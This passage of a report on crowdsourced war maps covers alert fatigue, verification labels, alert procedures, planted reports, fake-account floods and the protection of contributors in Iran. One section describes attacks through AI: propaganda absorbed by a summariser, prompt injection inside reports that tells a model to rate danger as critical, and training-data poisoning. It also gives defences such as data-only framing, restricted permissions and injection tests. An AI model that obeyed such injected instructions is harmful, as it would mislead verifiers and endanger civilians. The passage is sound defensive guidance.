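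*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) provides the best wartime evidence on how people respond to alerts. It uses location data from 17 million mobile devices to track movement after more than 3,000 air raid alerts between March and September 2022. In the first months, people moved quickly after an alert, and changes in altitude suggested that many went underground. By late summer, both reactions were much weaker. The response weakened just as much among people who were away from home when the alert came, so a switch to sheltering in an inner room at home probably doesn't explain the decline.

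Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that there would have been 1,269 to 1,617 more civilian casualties, equal to 35 to 45 percent of those recorded, if nobody had moved in response to the alerts or if people had moved only as little as they did by late summer. They also estimated that people could have avoided another 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in the later months if they had kept responding as they did at first.

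False alarms did not seem to explain the decline, which was about as large in places with fewer recent false alarms as in places with more. The decline was largest where people had spent the most time under alert in the previous three weeks, which suggests that true alerts, especially long ones, wear people out too. However, the researchers divided the alerts at the median false-alarm rate, so even the half with the lower rate may have included many false alarms. People may also be more forgiving when an air force warns of a real missile that lands elsewhere than when volunteers running a map warn of a missile that nobody fired.

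Alerts disrupt business and work even when the threat is real. In October 2026, they closed Ukrainian shopping malls for 32.5 percent of their opening hours, almost three times the share a year earlier (Shakhova, 2026, *Air raid alerts shut Ukrainian malls for record one-third of opening hours*). After Russia stepped up its drone attacks on Kyiv in late August, alerts broke the working day into short stretches (Zoh, Kelm and Garasym, 2026, *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv*).

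A team can add fatigue to the formula. Let F be the future harm from making people a little less likely to respond next time. If every alert has this effect, whether true or false, the team should send one only when:

p > (C_F + F) / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose again that C_F is 1 and C_M is 20, and that each alert permanently reduces the response to later ones by 1 percent. If the team expects to warn people about 10 more real dangers, sending an alert now will lose 1 percent of the benefit of each of those warnings. F is then 10 × 20 × 0.01, or 2, and the threshold is 3 / 21.

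| Real dangers still to come | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue ignored | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 14% |
| 30 | 6 | 33% |
| 50 | 10 | 52% |

The 1 percent figure is invented, and people may recover their attention after a quiet month, which would make F smaller. Missed events can also destroy trust, which pushes the threshold back down. The table still shows how far a small loss of attention could move the threshold in a long war.

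It also shows why a person should check flagged reports before the team sends an alert. In the quiet period, a flagged report has a 15 percent probability of being true, which barely passes the second threshold. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of the true flags and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the false ones. That leaves 81 true reports and about 50 false ones, which raises the probability to 62 percent and passes every threshold in the table. However, the verifier also rejects 9 true reports, in addition to the 10 that the classifier missed.

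### What Sentry had that a crowd map lacks

The company Hala Systems launched Sentry, an air raid warning system in Syria, in August 2016 with Syria Civil Defence, the rescue group known as the White Helmets. Observers watched the sky and entered each aircraft's type and heading in a phone app. Software compared these sightings with earlier strikes to predict where and when the aircraft might attack. According to *Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (Hale, Poulson and colleagues, 2023), the system also drew on acoustic sensors, news sites and social media, and it sounded an alarm only after receiving several credible reports.

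The warnings gave people enough time to act. Uri's *Civilian protection through technology* reports that they came nearly eight minutes before a potential attack on average, and that 82 percent came at least five minutes before. These figures cover only warnings from 11 to 30 September 2016 that named a possible target zone. Because they measure time before potential attacks, they do not show how many attacks took place.

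There is less evidence about Sentry's accuracy. Local partners told Hale and colleagues that it was faster and more reliable than anything they had used before. Hurras, an organisation that ran schools, said that Sentry had given advance warning of every attack on its facilities. This suggests that Sentry missed few attacks there, but doesn't show how often its warnings were false. Sentry sent an average of 140 warnings a day, but a published false-alert rate is hard to find.

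Sentry's effect on deaths is also uncertain. Hala first estimated that timely warnings cut deaths by 20 to 30 percent, and later settled on 20 percent. Its co-founder put the figure at 27 percent in Arab News' *Air raid warning tech gives Syrians life-saving minutes*, but acknowledged that reliable statistics were hard to get. Hale and colleagues did not check Hala's method, but they found wide agreement that people had used the extra minutes to protect themselves, so Sentry probably saved lives.

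A map like Mahsa Alert could adopt the requirement for several reports, but it could not easily recruit observers like Sentry's. Hala vetted and trained its observers and monitored their performance, which should have kept false reports rare. It also wanted an app that would let any civilian report a threat, with software to score each report's reliability, but the app was still a proof of concept when the grant for this work ended. Sentry's observers could also see aircraft before they attacked, though the system did not warn of artillery, mortars or missiles. Most of Mahsa Alert's contributors can report a strike only after it happens.

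### An empty map does not mean safety

InternetUA's *4 карти повітряних тривог, де видно шахеди і ракети* (2026) compares four online maps that Ukrainians can use to follow drones. The volunteer project Monitor shows the drones' approximate positions and directions, and updates about every 20 seconds while targets are in the air. Visit Kyiv, a city guide, collects posts from the air force and volunteer channels, and adds a marker when several channels mention the same target, though they may be repeating a single source. It estimates the arrival time from the target's average speed and earlier course, so the estimate can be wrong if the drone turns.

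Stfalcon, the company behind Ukraine's main alert app, says its map omits ballistic missiles and anything faster than 2,000 kilometres an hour. Monitor's team says the positions it shows are approximate and delayed, and that it does not track every drone. Both warn people not to treat an empty map as a sign of safety. InternetUA advises readers to go to a shelter when the official alert sounds, without waiting to check the map.

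Official warnings also have gaps. A Defence Ministry adviser admitted in July 2026 that alerts sometimes failed or came late, and a ballistic missile can reach Kyiv in two to four minutes (Fenbert, 2026, *'A missile reaches Kyiv in 2-4 minutes'*). No volunteer could receive, check and publish a resident's report in that time, so the operators of a crowd map should tell users plainly that it cannot warn them of such attacks.

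An empty area on a crowd map is hard to interpret, because fear or an internet shutdown may have stopped people reporting. The team could shade districts with no reports for a day and label them "no recent information". People planning a journey would then know that the team can't tell whether those districts are safe.

### Labels that say what the team knows

*The Challenge of Verifying Crowdsourced Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2010) describes how the Haiti map's team included doubtful reports, tagged them by how much it trusted them, and looked for clusters. This was reasonable in a disaster, where an aid worker could look at a cluster and check further. In a war, one copied rumour or a set of planted reports could produce the same cluster, and the reader may be a civilian deciding which road to take.

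Ushahidi's own research found that the labels "verified" and "unverified" were too crude. Ford says that "unverified" could describe a report the team suspected was false or an honest one that lacked details. A reader should treat the two very differently. Ford also argues that people may want to see the context and judge for themselves, since a "verified" tag is worthless to anyone who does not trust the team behind it.

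Groups that count war deaths face a similar problem when they cannot tell whether a dead person was a civilian or a fighter. Some publish a separate total for these people instead of guessing. Airwars did something similar in the Tehran case when it said that a strike was likely but left open who had carried it out. A mapping team could use five labels:

- Not yet checked: nobody has examined the report.
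- Could not confirm: a verifier examined it and found too little evidence either way.
- Partly confirmed: the team has established some of the facts, and the entry names the ones still in doubt.
- Confirmed: independent evidence supports the event, place and time.
- Found to be false: the team has evidence against the report and has left a note to stop it from spreading again.

Each entry should also give the time of the last check and a short reason, such as "two videos match the building, date uncertain". The safest default in a war is to keep unchecked reports off the public map. A team that publishes some of them should show an area instead of a point, and should never send them as phone alerts. Labels are easily lost when someone shares a screenshot, so the words "not confirmed" belong in the headline.

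### A procedure for sending alerts

A team can set its alert rules before an attack, while people have time to debate them. The example below has three levels. Its percentages are starting points that the team should adjust to the consequences of each action.

| Level | What it asks people to do | How sure the team must be | Who releases it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map entry | Nothing | Depends on the label | One verifier | After a time set for each kind of event |
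| Caution | Something cheap and safe, such as avoiding a junction | About 15% | The verifier and the shift leader | When the danger is due to pass, or after 3 hours if that is unknown |
| Urgent alert | Something costly or risky, such as leaving a building | At least 50% | Two people, one of whom did not verify the report | At a stated deadline, or after 1 hour |

Alert levels let people save their greatest effort for the greatest dangers. Hale and colleagues explain that Sentry's lights in hospitals, for example, showed yellow when a plane was 25 to 50 kilometres away, red when the hospital itself was probably the target, and blue when staff should expect casualties from a strike nearby. Schools had no blue light because teachers had no use for it.

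Ukraine introduced two air alert levels in 2026, after President Zelensky announced them on 2 September. The aim was to make life more predictable, according to *Zelensky announces new air alert system as Russia strikes Kyiv* (Heins, 2026). Yellow means a drone raid and red means missiles or a massed attack, and each has its own siren sound (Izvestia Ukraine, *В Україні вводять два рівні повітряних тривог*, 2026). Malls still lost a record share of their hours in October, but Russia had also intensified its attacks, so this does not show whether the levels helped.

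AI can group the reports, draft the alert and show the team which evidence is missing, but a person should release every caution and urgent alert. A second person should open the evidence, not just read the first person's summary. The rota needs to name two people and a substitute for each shift, including at night. If only one person can be reached, the team could let that person send a caution but not an urgent alert. One person is enough for an official evacuation notice, because they can compare it with the original and pass it on with its source.

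Every alert should carry an expiry time, so that a phone can remove it without an internet connection. During an internet shutdown, a phone may receive an alert hours late, so the app should discard an alert that has already expired or show it as old. When an alert expires, the app should show "expired, no new information". The team should write "danger over" only if it has evidence of that. Shorter alerts may also reduce fatigue, since time under alert seemed to matter strongly in Ukraine.

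Alerts need to tell people what to do more than persuade them of the danger. *Saving Lives During War* (Pompeo, 2025) reports a 2022 survey experiment in which 2,006 Ukrainians judged messages with a clear evacuation plan to be much more effective, while different ways of framing the danger made little difference. The experiment measured people's opinions of the messages, not whether they would have left. Giving reasons may also help. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the response was about 50 percent stronger when local alerts coincided with nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence.

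An alert should therefore name the danger, the place, the action, the strength of the evidence and the time of the next update. For the village that soldiers had threatened to shell, a caution might read:

"The village may be shelled tonight, according to one resident. We have not confirmed this. If you have a cellar, sleep there. We will send an update by 22:00. This alert expires at 06:00."

The advice takes little effort to follow, so the team can give it on weak evidence if it judges that the report passes the lower threshold. It should not tell the village to flee based on one anonymous text, which someone might have sent to empty the houses or fill the road. Speakers of each language can write these messages in advance, with blanks for the place and time, so nobody has to rely on machine translation during an attack.

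A correction should go to everyone who received the alert, through the same channels and with the same kind of notification. Changing the map is not enough, because people who acted on the alert may never check the map again. The team can number each alert and record the areas and channels it went to, without recording recipients' names. It should also contact radio stations and other channels that repeated the alert, and ask users abroad to pass the correction on to any relatives they warned.

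A correction should say what was wrong, what people should do now and, as far as the team can safely explain it, why the mistake happened. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* gives governments similar advice about explaining false alarms. The correction must also make clear whether the danger never existed or the team can no longer confirm it. In the second case, telling people to go home could be a worse mistake than the original alert. If a phone comes back online after both messages have gone out, it should show the correction first.

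The usual alert channel may fail. On 1 November 2026, hackers broke into Ukraine's alert system and sent false warnings of nuclear, chemical and street-fighting threats, according to *Ukraine's air raid alert system hacked, Air Force says* (Ivanyshyn, 2026). Sentry lost a channel when Facebook changed its rules and blocked messages to subscribers who had not used Sentry's bot in the previous 24 hours. A team needs a second channel with separate passwords, and should tell users about it before the first one fails.

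## Detecting planted reports and attacks on the system

The methods described so far mostly guard against honest mistakes, but some people will deliberately sabotage a war map. They may want to get a false event published, bury a true one, discredit the team or take the service down. Defending against one of these can make another easier. For example, a team that demands more evidence before publishing is harder to fool, but each planted report then takes longer to check.

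### False events

Mahsa Alert once received a tip that someone was launching missiles from a building, which the team later identified as a girls' dormitory at a university. Ahmadian told Fox Business that the sender may have wanted to mislead the forces choosing targets, because civilian deaths would help the Iranian government's propaganda. Fox Business could not verify this, and a neighbour who misread a flash or a loud noise could have sent the same tip. Either way, the team would need to identify the building before publishing anything about it.

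A team can hold every report that names a site as military until two people have checked the evidence and found out who uses the building. The delay matters little for a permanent base but a lot for a launcher that moves. Under the half-life rule used for ranking, a report with an eight-hour half-life loses 1 − 2^(−6/8), or about 40 percent, of its usefulness during a six-hour hold, while one with a 30-day half-life loses less than 1 percent. During the hold, the team can still advise people to avoid the area, without naming the building, if the evidence passes the threshold for a caution.

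An attacker can also fake the corroboration. Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to revolt. They concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison between 11:17 and 12:18, and the network began posting about it during the attack:

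| Tehran time | What the network posted |
|---|---|
| 11:52 | A first mention of an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | An AI-generated video of a strike on the prison entrance |
| 12:09 and 12:33 | Claims from other accounts to have heard the explosions |
| From 12:36 | Calls to go to the prison and free the inmates, with assurances that the area was safe |

Several international news outlets republished the video as real. Most of the calls for people to go to the prison got almost no genuine response, but one had 46,000 views.

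The strike on the prison did happen, so a verifier who checked only that claim would have correctly confirmed it. The more dangerous claim was that people could safely go there. A team should therefore check each claim in a report separately and require separate evidence for any claim that a place is now safe.

With an LLM, one person can write dozens of fake witness accounts that differ in wording, dialect and detail. The number of messages is then very weak evidence, so the team has to count independent sources. It can group all the reports that might come from one source and count the group as one report until there is evidence that they have different sources, such as footage from different angles.

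The network's accounts posted during the same hours, through the same less common version of X, and with identical strings of hashtags. Their profile pictures were stolen and hid the person's identity. All of the accounts in the first set that researchers identified were created in 2023, and almost all posted nothing until January 2025. Software can search for these patterns, but some of them also fit honest people who are afraid. Many genuine contributors will hide their faces and have no earlier posts. Shared posting hours may only mean that the internet came back after an outage. Identical hashtags are stronger evidence, though people copy those too.

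When the team counts origins, some true events will stay at "could not confirm" even though several people reported them. For example, ten families who send their videos through one cousin abroad may look like a single source. The team can ask the cousin how many people filmed the event, without asking who they are.

Planted reports can come from any side. Tuquero (2026) reports that Iran also used fake accounts during the 2026 war and released AI-generated images through state-linked channels. A team of Iranian exiles may find false reports against the government easier to believe, so it should test reports against the government as strictly as any others.

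Someone inside a mapping organisation can also plant a false event, and the motive may be money. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, admitted in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that someone had made an unauthorised edit to its map of the war in Ukraine on the night of 15 November. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the edit showed a false Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad and disappeared after the betting site Polymarket had used the map to settle a bet. The timing suggests that someone made the edit to win the bet, but the institute did not say who made it or why.

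A team may not be able to stop gamblers from using its map. Ten days after the false edit, a tool for Polymarket users added the map made by the Ukrainian project DeepState, and DeepState then accused Polymarket of using its data for gambling, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025).

The Institute for the Study of War now displays a note while its staff are editing the map, so readers know which version is final. The note would not stop a dishonest editor, but requiring a second person to approve each change would make a dishonest edit harder. If the invented team publishes 60 entries a day and each approval takes two minutes, approvals would take two hours, or about 7 percent of the team's 1,800 available minutes. The team should also log every change under the editor's pseudonym, so that it can find and undo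 everything one account did.

### Floods and buried reports

An attacker can hide a true report by sending hundreds of false ones. *Ukrainian Citizens Are Using a Bot to Help Spot Russian Troops* describes an early chatbot through which Ukrainians reported Russian troop movements. An official said that Russian bots often flooded it with false information and that verifying reports took a long time.

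Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, emails fake stories to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate, according to WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts more than 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024, many of them made with AI. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* suggests that the senders probably want to distract researchers from more pressing work, or to get publicity when researchers debunk the stories.

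The campaign became less effective once its targets recognised it. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that fact-checkers in Croatia at first took the emails for genuine enquiries. A colleague in Montenegro said the emails wasted time but did not disrupt the whole newsroom. Fact-checkers then warned each other and learned to spot the emails, which were in English and full of alarming words and links. Mapping teams can also warn each other, but they should share the wording of suspicious messages rather than the senders' details, because some senders may be genuine.

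Ignoring a flood of reports is harder for a mapping team because one of them may be a real warning. The hypothetical team can make 100 checks a day, 75 of which go to the reports with the highest scores. If 300 new accounts each planted a report of grave danger, those reports could take all 75 checks, because the ranking rule treats every report as true. The safeguard that requires someone to look at each severe report within 24 hours would make things worse, because at five minutes each, the 300 reports would take 1,500 of the team's 1,800 minutes.

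During a flood of reports, the team could reserve 35 of the 75 checks for sources that have sent accurate reports before, and assign the other 40 at random to reports from new sources. If 40 of the 340 reports from new sources that day are honest, each has about a 12 percent chance of being checked, so the team will check only about five of them. This protects known contributors at the expense of new ones, so the team should stop when the flood ends.

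Software can reduce the work by finding planted reports that share a template. If 200 reports look alike, the team can check a random 30. If all 30 are false, the team can reasonably move the group down the queue but should not delete it, because as many as 17 of the 200 could plausibly still be true.

Grouping gives attackers another way to get true reports rejected. They could send an obviously fake video of a real strike, which software would group with the genuine reports. A verifier who rejects the whole group because of the fake also rejects the evidence of the strike. Verifiers should therefore reject reports individually, which takes a few extra clicks.

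Maps that let users remove entries have a similar weakness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested attacks on Waze, a navigation app whose users report accidents and traffic jams. Two users in a row could delete an event by saying it was not there. The researchers also simulated 1,000 vehicles on one server and kept a false traffic jam on the map throughout an hour-long test on an empty Texas highway. Waze may have changed since, but two fake accounts could remove a checkpoint warning from a war map that used the same deletion rule.

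The team should require evidence as strong for removing a warning as for adding one. Until it has that evidence, it can label the entry "one person reports that this checkpoint has gone". This means some outdated warnings will stay up and people will take unnecessary detours.

### Attacks that work through the AI

An AI system can also spread propaganda that nobody aimed at it. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes a system that the organisation Data Friendly Space used after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar to retrieve documents from a collection and summarise them with an LLM. The system took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis updates in its language and layout. Reviewers at the Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed the propaganda during a manual check, and Data Friendly Space's staff overrode the system to exclude it.

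The propaganda got in even though people had chosen the system's sources in advance. The system also made simpler mistakes, such as citing a UNICEF document while taking the information from a similar report about Cameroon. The case shows the value of reviewers who know the country, and their time is the main resource this defence requires. Because this is the organisation's own account of a single case, it doesn't show how often reviewers miss propaganda.

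If a mapping team links every sentence of a summary to its source, it can more easily find the affected claims when a source turns out to be unreliable. From the start, the team should visibly mark claims that rest on one source.

Prompt injection is a more direct attack. An LLM receives the team's instructions and the contributor's message together, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should only assess. A planted report might describe smoke over a street and then include an instruction to rate the danger as critical. The instruction could be in the message, in a photo, or in a language the verifier cannot read.

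The team can mark where the report begins and ends, and tell the model to treat everything in between only as data. This helps, but a cleverly worded instruction may still get through. The safer approach is to assume that some will, and to limit the damage:

- The model only fills in the fixed form described earlier, and ordinary software rejects any other output. The form has no field for whether a report is confirmed.
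- The model cannot publish, send messages, delete reports or open contributors' records.
- The model reads one report at a time, so an instruction in one report cannot change how it sorts the others.

With these limits, a successful injection achieves little more than a convincing false report would. It can put its own report in the wrong category or move it up the queue, where a verifier will open it. If the model could also publish alerts, the same injection might cause it to send a false one to thousands of people.

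The limits make triage slower and more expensive. Sorting 1,000 reports one at a time takes 1,000 requests to the model instead of perhaps 50 requests with 20 reports each, and the team pays to repeat its instructions in every request. People also have to approve steps that software could complete in seconds. Summaries are harder to protect because they have to combine reports. A team can reduce the risk by summarising only reports that a verifier has already read in the original.

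To test its defences, the team can add harmless instructions to 50 old reports, in each language it receives and inside some images, and compare the forms the model fills in for the reports with and without those instructions. Even if no form changes, the true failure rate for instructions like these could still be about 6 percent. An attacker can also keep trying new wordings until one works, so a good result is not a reason to give the model more power. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

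A team that trains its own classifier has to watch for training-data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false examples to the training data to skew the classifier's results. Rare categories are the easiest to corrupt because they have few genuine examples. If a team has 40 genuine examples of threats and an attacker adds 20 false ones, a third of the threat examples are false. The classifier might then associate threats with one district and miss them elsewhere.

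To prevent this, the team can train only on reports that two people have labelled, and limit how many examples come from any one source. It should also keep a fixed set of trusted old reports, test each new version on them and go back to the previous version if the results get worse. These precautions slow the classifier's learning, so if people start using a new slang word for a checkpoint, it may not recognise the word for weeks.

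Planted reports can distort a team's records even if the team doesn't train a model. The ranking rule uses c, the chance that a verifier can settle a report, which the team estimates from past cases. Suppose verifiers have opened 100 text-only reports from a district and settled 20, so c is 0.2. If they then open 100 planted text-only reports that nobody can confirm or disprove, c falls to 0.1, which halves the score of every genuine text-only report from that district. The team can leave suspected planted batches out of the estimate. The checks it reserves for text-only reports are unaffected because they don't use c.

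### Attacks on the team's name and service

False tips can also damage a team's credibility. According to Fox Business, this is the Iranian government's aim in sending them to Mahsa Alert. A single published mistake may be enough, because critics can share a screenshot of it for months. The team can limit the damage by keeping each correction visible beside the original claim and publishing how many entries it has corrected. Critics can use this record too, but it lets readers compare the number of mistakes with the number of entries that were right.

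Attackers can avoid the team's checks by copying its app or chatbot. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, runs a chatbot to expose Russian recruiters, and it warned that Russia had made fake copies. Chuguiv Gromada's *The enemy is cloning government chatbots* counts six copies of the chatbot that Ukrainians use to report enemy forces. It warns that some cloned chatbots do not work, but others can steal money or pass data to the enemy. A fake map could send false alerts in the team's name and collect the names of people who thought they were contributing to the real one.

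Similar tricks are common in the conflict with Iran. Miaan Group's *Iran's Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes fake Telegram channels and Instagram accounts whose names differed slightly from those of real media outlets and citizen journalists. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that attackers had registered thousands of web domains with names related to the conflict.

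The SSU tells people to open its chatbot only through its official pages and to check the spelling of the address. This advice is harder to follow when a government blocks the official pages and people depend on forwarded links. The real app can include an offline list of the team's channels, but this helps only people who already have the app.

Mahsa Alert lost its original web domain to an attack that never touched its server. According to the project's account on Raznet, in February 2026 someone built a working Windows trojan, a program that secretly gives an attacker access to a computer, and set it to use Mahsa Alert's domain as its control server. The attacker uploaded the trojan to a site that shares malware samples with security companies, whose automated systems detected it contacting the domain. Within 48 hours, dozens of companies had flagged the domain as malicious, and firewalls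 around the world began to block it.

The team checked its server and found no sign of a break-in. The server had answered the trojan's regular requests with the map's ordinary home page. The security companies could have discovered this with a simple check. Instead, some treated other companies' warnings as corroboration, although they had all examined the same sample.

The team estimated that the attack took about a day to prepare. It also estimated that getting off every blocklist would take three to six months, so the team moved to a new domain. It has "medium-high confidence" that the attacker had links to a state, but Miaan Group says that nobody can be certain who carried out any of the attacks it studied.

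Other teams can prepare by registering a second domain, telling users about it in advance and checking blocklists every day. Registration costs little, but each extra official address makes fake ones harder to recognise. Maps people have already downloaded will keep working in the meantime but will gradually go out of date.

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a site so many requests that ordinary visitors cannot load it. Miaan Group analysed an attack on an Iranian human rights site registered in France. During the attack, the site took about 24 minutes on average to respond. One address sent 98.9 percent of the malicious requests. Some of the rest came from Iranian telecommunications networks, which suggests a link to the state but does not prove one.

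A site can easily block one address, but to stop an attack from thousands of addresses it usually needs a protection company to filter all its traffic. That company can then see visitors' internet addresses, and the site depends on the company's judgement. Mahsa Alert used Cloudflare for this, and during the trojan attack Cloudflare flagged the domain as phishing.

Attackers may also target the verifiers' computers. A Serbian fact-checker told SEE Check that after months of harmless emails, someone might open a link that installs spyware. In one set of phishing campaigns that Miaan Group recorded, 38 percent of targets clicked the malicious link. Telling verifiers never to click is unrealistic because their job involves opening files from strangers. They can open those files on a separate computer with no access to contributors' details, though this slows their work.

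### Anonymous contributors and fake accounts

Many of these attacks take little effort because a team that accepts anonymous reports cannot easily tell 300 people from one person with 300 accounts. Checking identities would make such attacks much harder. Ukraine's chatbot for reporting enemy forces now requires users to log in through Diia, the government's app for identity documents and public services. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*, the minister Mykhailo Fedorov says this keeps out Russian hoaxes and that the reports are still "depersonalized".

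Fedorov offers no figures, but the login probably stops most automated accounts. It shows that the sender has a Ukrainian identity, but not that they saw what they describe. Someone under occupation might also send a false report under threat. More seriously, the login only suits people who trust their government with their names. Mahsa Alert's contributors are hiding from their government, and a leaked list of their identities would be extremely dangerous.

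Wang and colleagues proposed a defence for Waze against simulated phones that does not require users' names. Phones that pass close to each other exchange a code over Wi-Fi, and the service records the encounter. Over time, real phones form links with many others, while simulated ones have almost none. The exchange worked 98 percent of the time between cars less than 80 metres apart on a highway. In a war, however, the same data would show which contributors had been near each other, so a mapping team should not collect it.

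Source histories kept under pseudonyms are a better compromise. The team gives each willing contributor a random code, with no name or phone number attached, and records how many of their reports it confirmed, found to be false or could not settle. Only reports of things that were not yet public should count in the contributor's favour, because otherwise a fake account could earn a good record by repeating the news.

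Patient attackers can still build a good record. The accounts that posted about Evin Prison had existed since 2023, and an attacker could send 20 true reports about minor events before sending a false one about a major event. A good record should therefore count as limited evidence. In the earlier example, one report from an unknown source raised the probability of a strike from 5 to 17 percent. If a report from a source with a good record is twice as strong as evidence, it raises the probability to about 30 percent, well below the 50 percent needed for an urgent alert.

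Anyone who seizes a contributor's unlocked phone may also be able to send reports under the owner's code and benefit from the owner's good record. During the protests of early 2026, Miaan Group's help desk received 763 requests related to arrests and confiscated devices in 31 days. The team can let contributors cancel a code from another device, and can treat a source as new after 30 days of silence. But Iran's shutdown lasted 88 days, so the 30-day rule would erase the records of many honest contributors.

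People should still be able to send a single report without a code, because those at the greatest risk may write only once. The reserved checks and the random draw give their reports some chance of being read. The team should store as little as possible about people who accept a code, because the code links their reports, and the places and times in those reports could reveal where they live.

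## Keeping contributors from being identified

A pseudonymous code keeps a contributor's name out of the team's records, but the authorities can still identify the person by searching a phone, getting records from a mobile operator, breaking into the team's database, or working out which window a published video was filmed from.

### Arrests for filming strikes

By 9 March 2026, the intelligence arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had published two videos of people it had arrested, allegedly for filming US and Israeli strikes from their windows and sharing the footage. Human Rights Watch said the videos included coerced confessions. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist at BBC Verify, warned that publishing a video's coordinates could reveal the home address of the person who filmed it.

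Two weeks later, police announced the arrest of 68 people accused of filming strike sites and sending the images to "hostile media", according to Iran International's *Iran police says 68 people were arrested over filming strike sites* (2026). HRANA's *Over 15 Citizens Arrested by IRGC Intelligence Agents in Isfahan* describes a group accused of sending images of strike sites and checkpoints to foreign media. Crisis maps collect the same kind of images.

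Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) reports that two women received 26 and 27 years in prison for having contact with "hostile networks" and sending them images and information. Hossein Ghavi, a member of Iran's Ahwazi Arab minority, died in custody after the IRGC arrested him in late March. Human rights groups said the authorities had accused him of filming bombed areas and sending the footage abroad.

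The authorities may have had other reasons for some of these arrests. Police said 67 of the 68 people had links to monarchists, for example. The reports also don't explain how investigators found the people they accused of filming, so they aren't evidence that a public map led to an arrest. But the punishments are severe enough that a team should assume identifying a contributor could lead to that person's death.

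Human Rights Watch faced this risk with a video from the January protests. Its researchers traced the video to a major road in a small town and considered naming the town for transparency. However, someone had clearly filmed it from an apartment building, and a colleague had documented security forces going to people's homes, searching their phones and arresting suspected uploaders. The researchers left out the town's name and kept the location vague, so readers could not check it themselves.

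People who appear in footage are also at risk. In September 2026, Iranian authorities arrested people accused of appearing in a video that had circulated, according to BSS's *Iran arrests alleged opposition supporters after video circulates* (2026).

### The Libya map's rules

The volunteers who mapped Libya in 2011 wrote rules to protect the people who sent them reports. Standby Task Force and UN OCHA's *Security Concerns for Libya Crisis Map* (2011) sets out these rules. A private, password-protected map held the full reports for volunteers and for staff approved by OCHA. A public map showed only each report's title and location, because the text and source link could contain names, social media accounts or videos of the people involved. Volunteers also went through existing titles to remove names.

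The public map showed only approximate positions for aid activities, usually one central point for a whole town or border area, unless news or social media had already given the location. According to a notice on the map, reproduced by Price (2011) in *New*, everything on it was already available online.

The map accepted no reports by text message. People in Libya were asked to open an account with Hushmail, an encrypted email service, and to summarise their report in the subject line, which would become the public title. They were also asked to leave out names that might endanger anyone. Volunteers had to log out whenever they left their computers and were told never to save their passwords. Those in hostile places were told to install Tor, which stops others on the network from seeing which websites a person visits.

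Keeping two maps and refusing text messages are still good ideas, but other parts of the rules have dated:

- Encrypted email often leaves the subject line readable to the email company. The rules also put the contributor's own wording on a public map, where anyone can now use AI to compare it with other posts.
- Only aid activities got approximate positions. The map asked contributors for locations "as detailed as possible", and no rule told volunteers to blur them before publication.
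- A post that is already public can still become more dangerous when a map repeats it. If the author gets frightened and deletes the post, the copy on the map remains.
- The private map was open to volunteers on a project that recruited some 300 of them, so one careless person could have exposed every report.
- The rules set no date for deleting anything and did not mention the hidden data in photo files.

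### The phone and the network

A contributor's phone can expose them because it may still hold the video and the conversation with the team. Dawn cites an Iranian news agency's report that four people were arrested for storing strike locations on their phones and sending them to a television channel. In Sudan, even carrying a phone could be dangerous. The team can ask contributors to delete the video and the chat once it has confirmed receipt. However, contributors then have no original to send if a verifier later needs a better copy, and specialists may still recover the deleted files.

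The mobile network keeps its own records. *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025), by Holistic Resilience, the nonprofit behind Mahsa Alert, describes an Iranian system that matches each mobile number with its owner's national ID number. Leaked documents describe another system that can locate a phone and force it onto the older 2G network, which is easier to intercept. Service providers must also keep traffic records for at least six months, including the time, duration and volume of each connection.

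A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts what someone sends, but the internet provider can still see when they sent it and roughly how much. In a hypothetical district, 50,000 phones each make one large upload a day, spread evenly. That is about 35 uploads a minute, or 2,100 an hour. If a shutdown leaves only 500 phones connected, there are about 21 uploads an hour, and most minutes have none. Anyone who knew the exact minute a video left the district could then probably identify the phone that sent it.

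The team should keep arrival times private. It should also hold back footage for a day or more, because a video published ten minutes after a strike must have left the area within those ten minutes. The team can still issue a warning immediately without the footage.

The app used to send a report can also expose the contributor. Audits described by Filterwatch (2024) found that the Iranian messaging apps Eitaa, Rubika and Bale lacked end-to-end encryption, which would have stopped their servers from reading messages. The servers also monitored which websites people visited. A team should refuse reports sent through these apps or by text message, even though this excludes people who have no other connection during a shutdown.

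### The account, the file and the database

A Telegram account can show the team a contributor's name, photo and sometimes phone number, and Telegram's ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted. According to the App Store page for Holistic Resilience's *Mahsa Alert*, the developer collects no data from the iPhone app, but that claim does not cover reports people send through Telegram.

Even a first name and a photo could be enough to find someone. Filterwatch's *Channels, Bots, and Extortion* describes Telegram channels that published photos of protesters and asked followers to identify them to the IRGC. Some of the images that such channels published in one western province had first appeared in friends-and-family groups on Eitaa. A contributor who sends the same video to the team and to a family group runs an extra risk, because anyone in the group may recognise it on the map.

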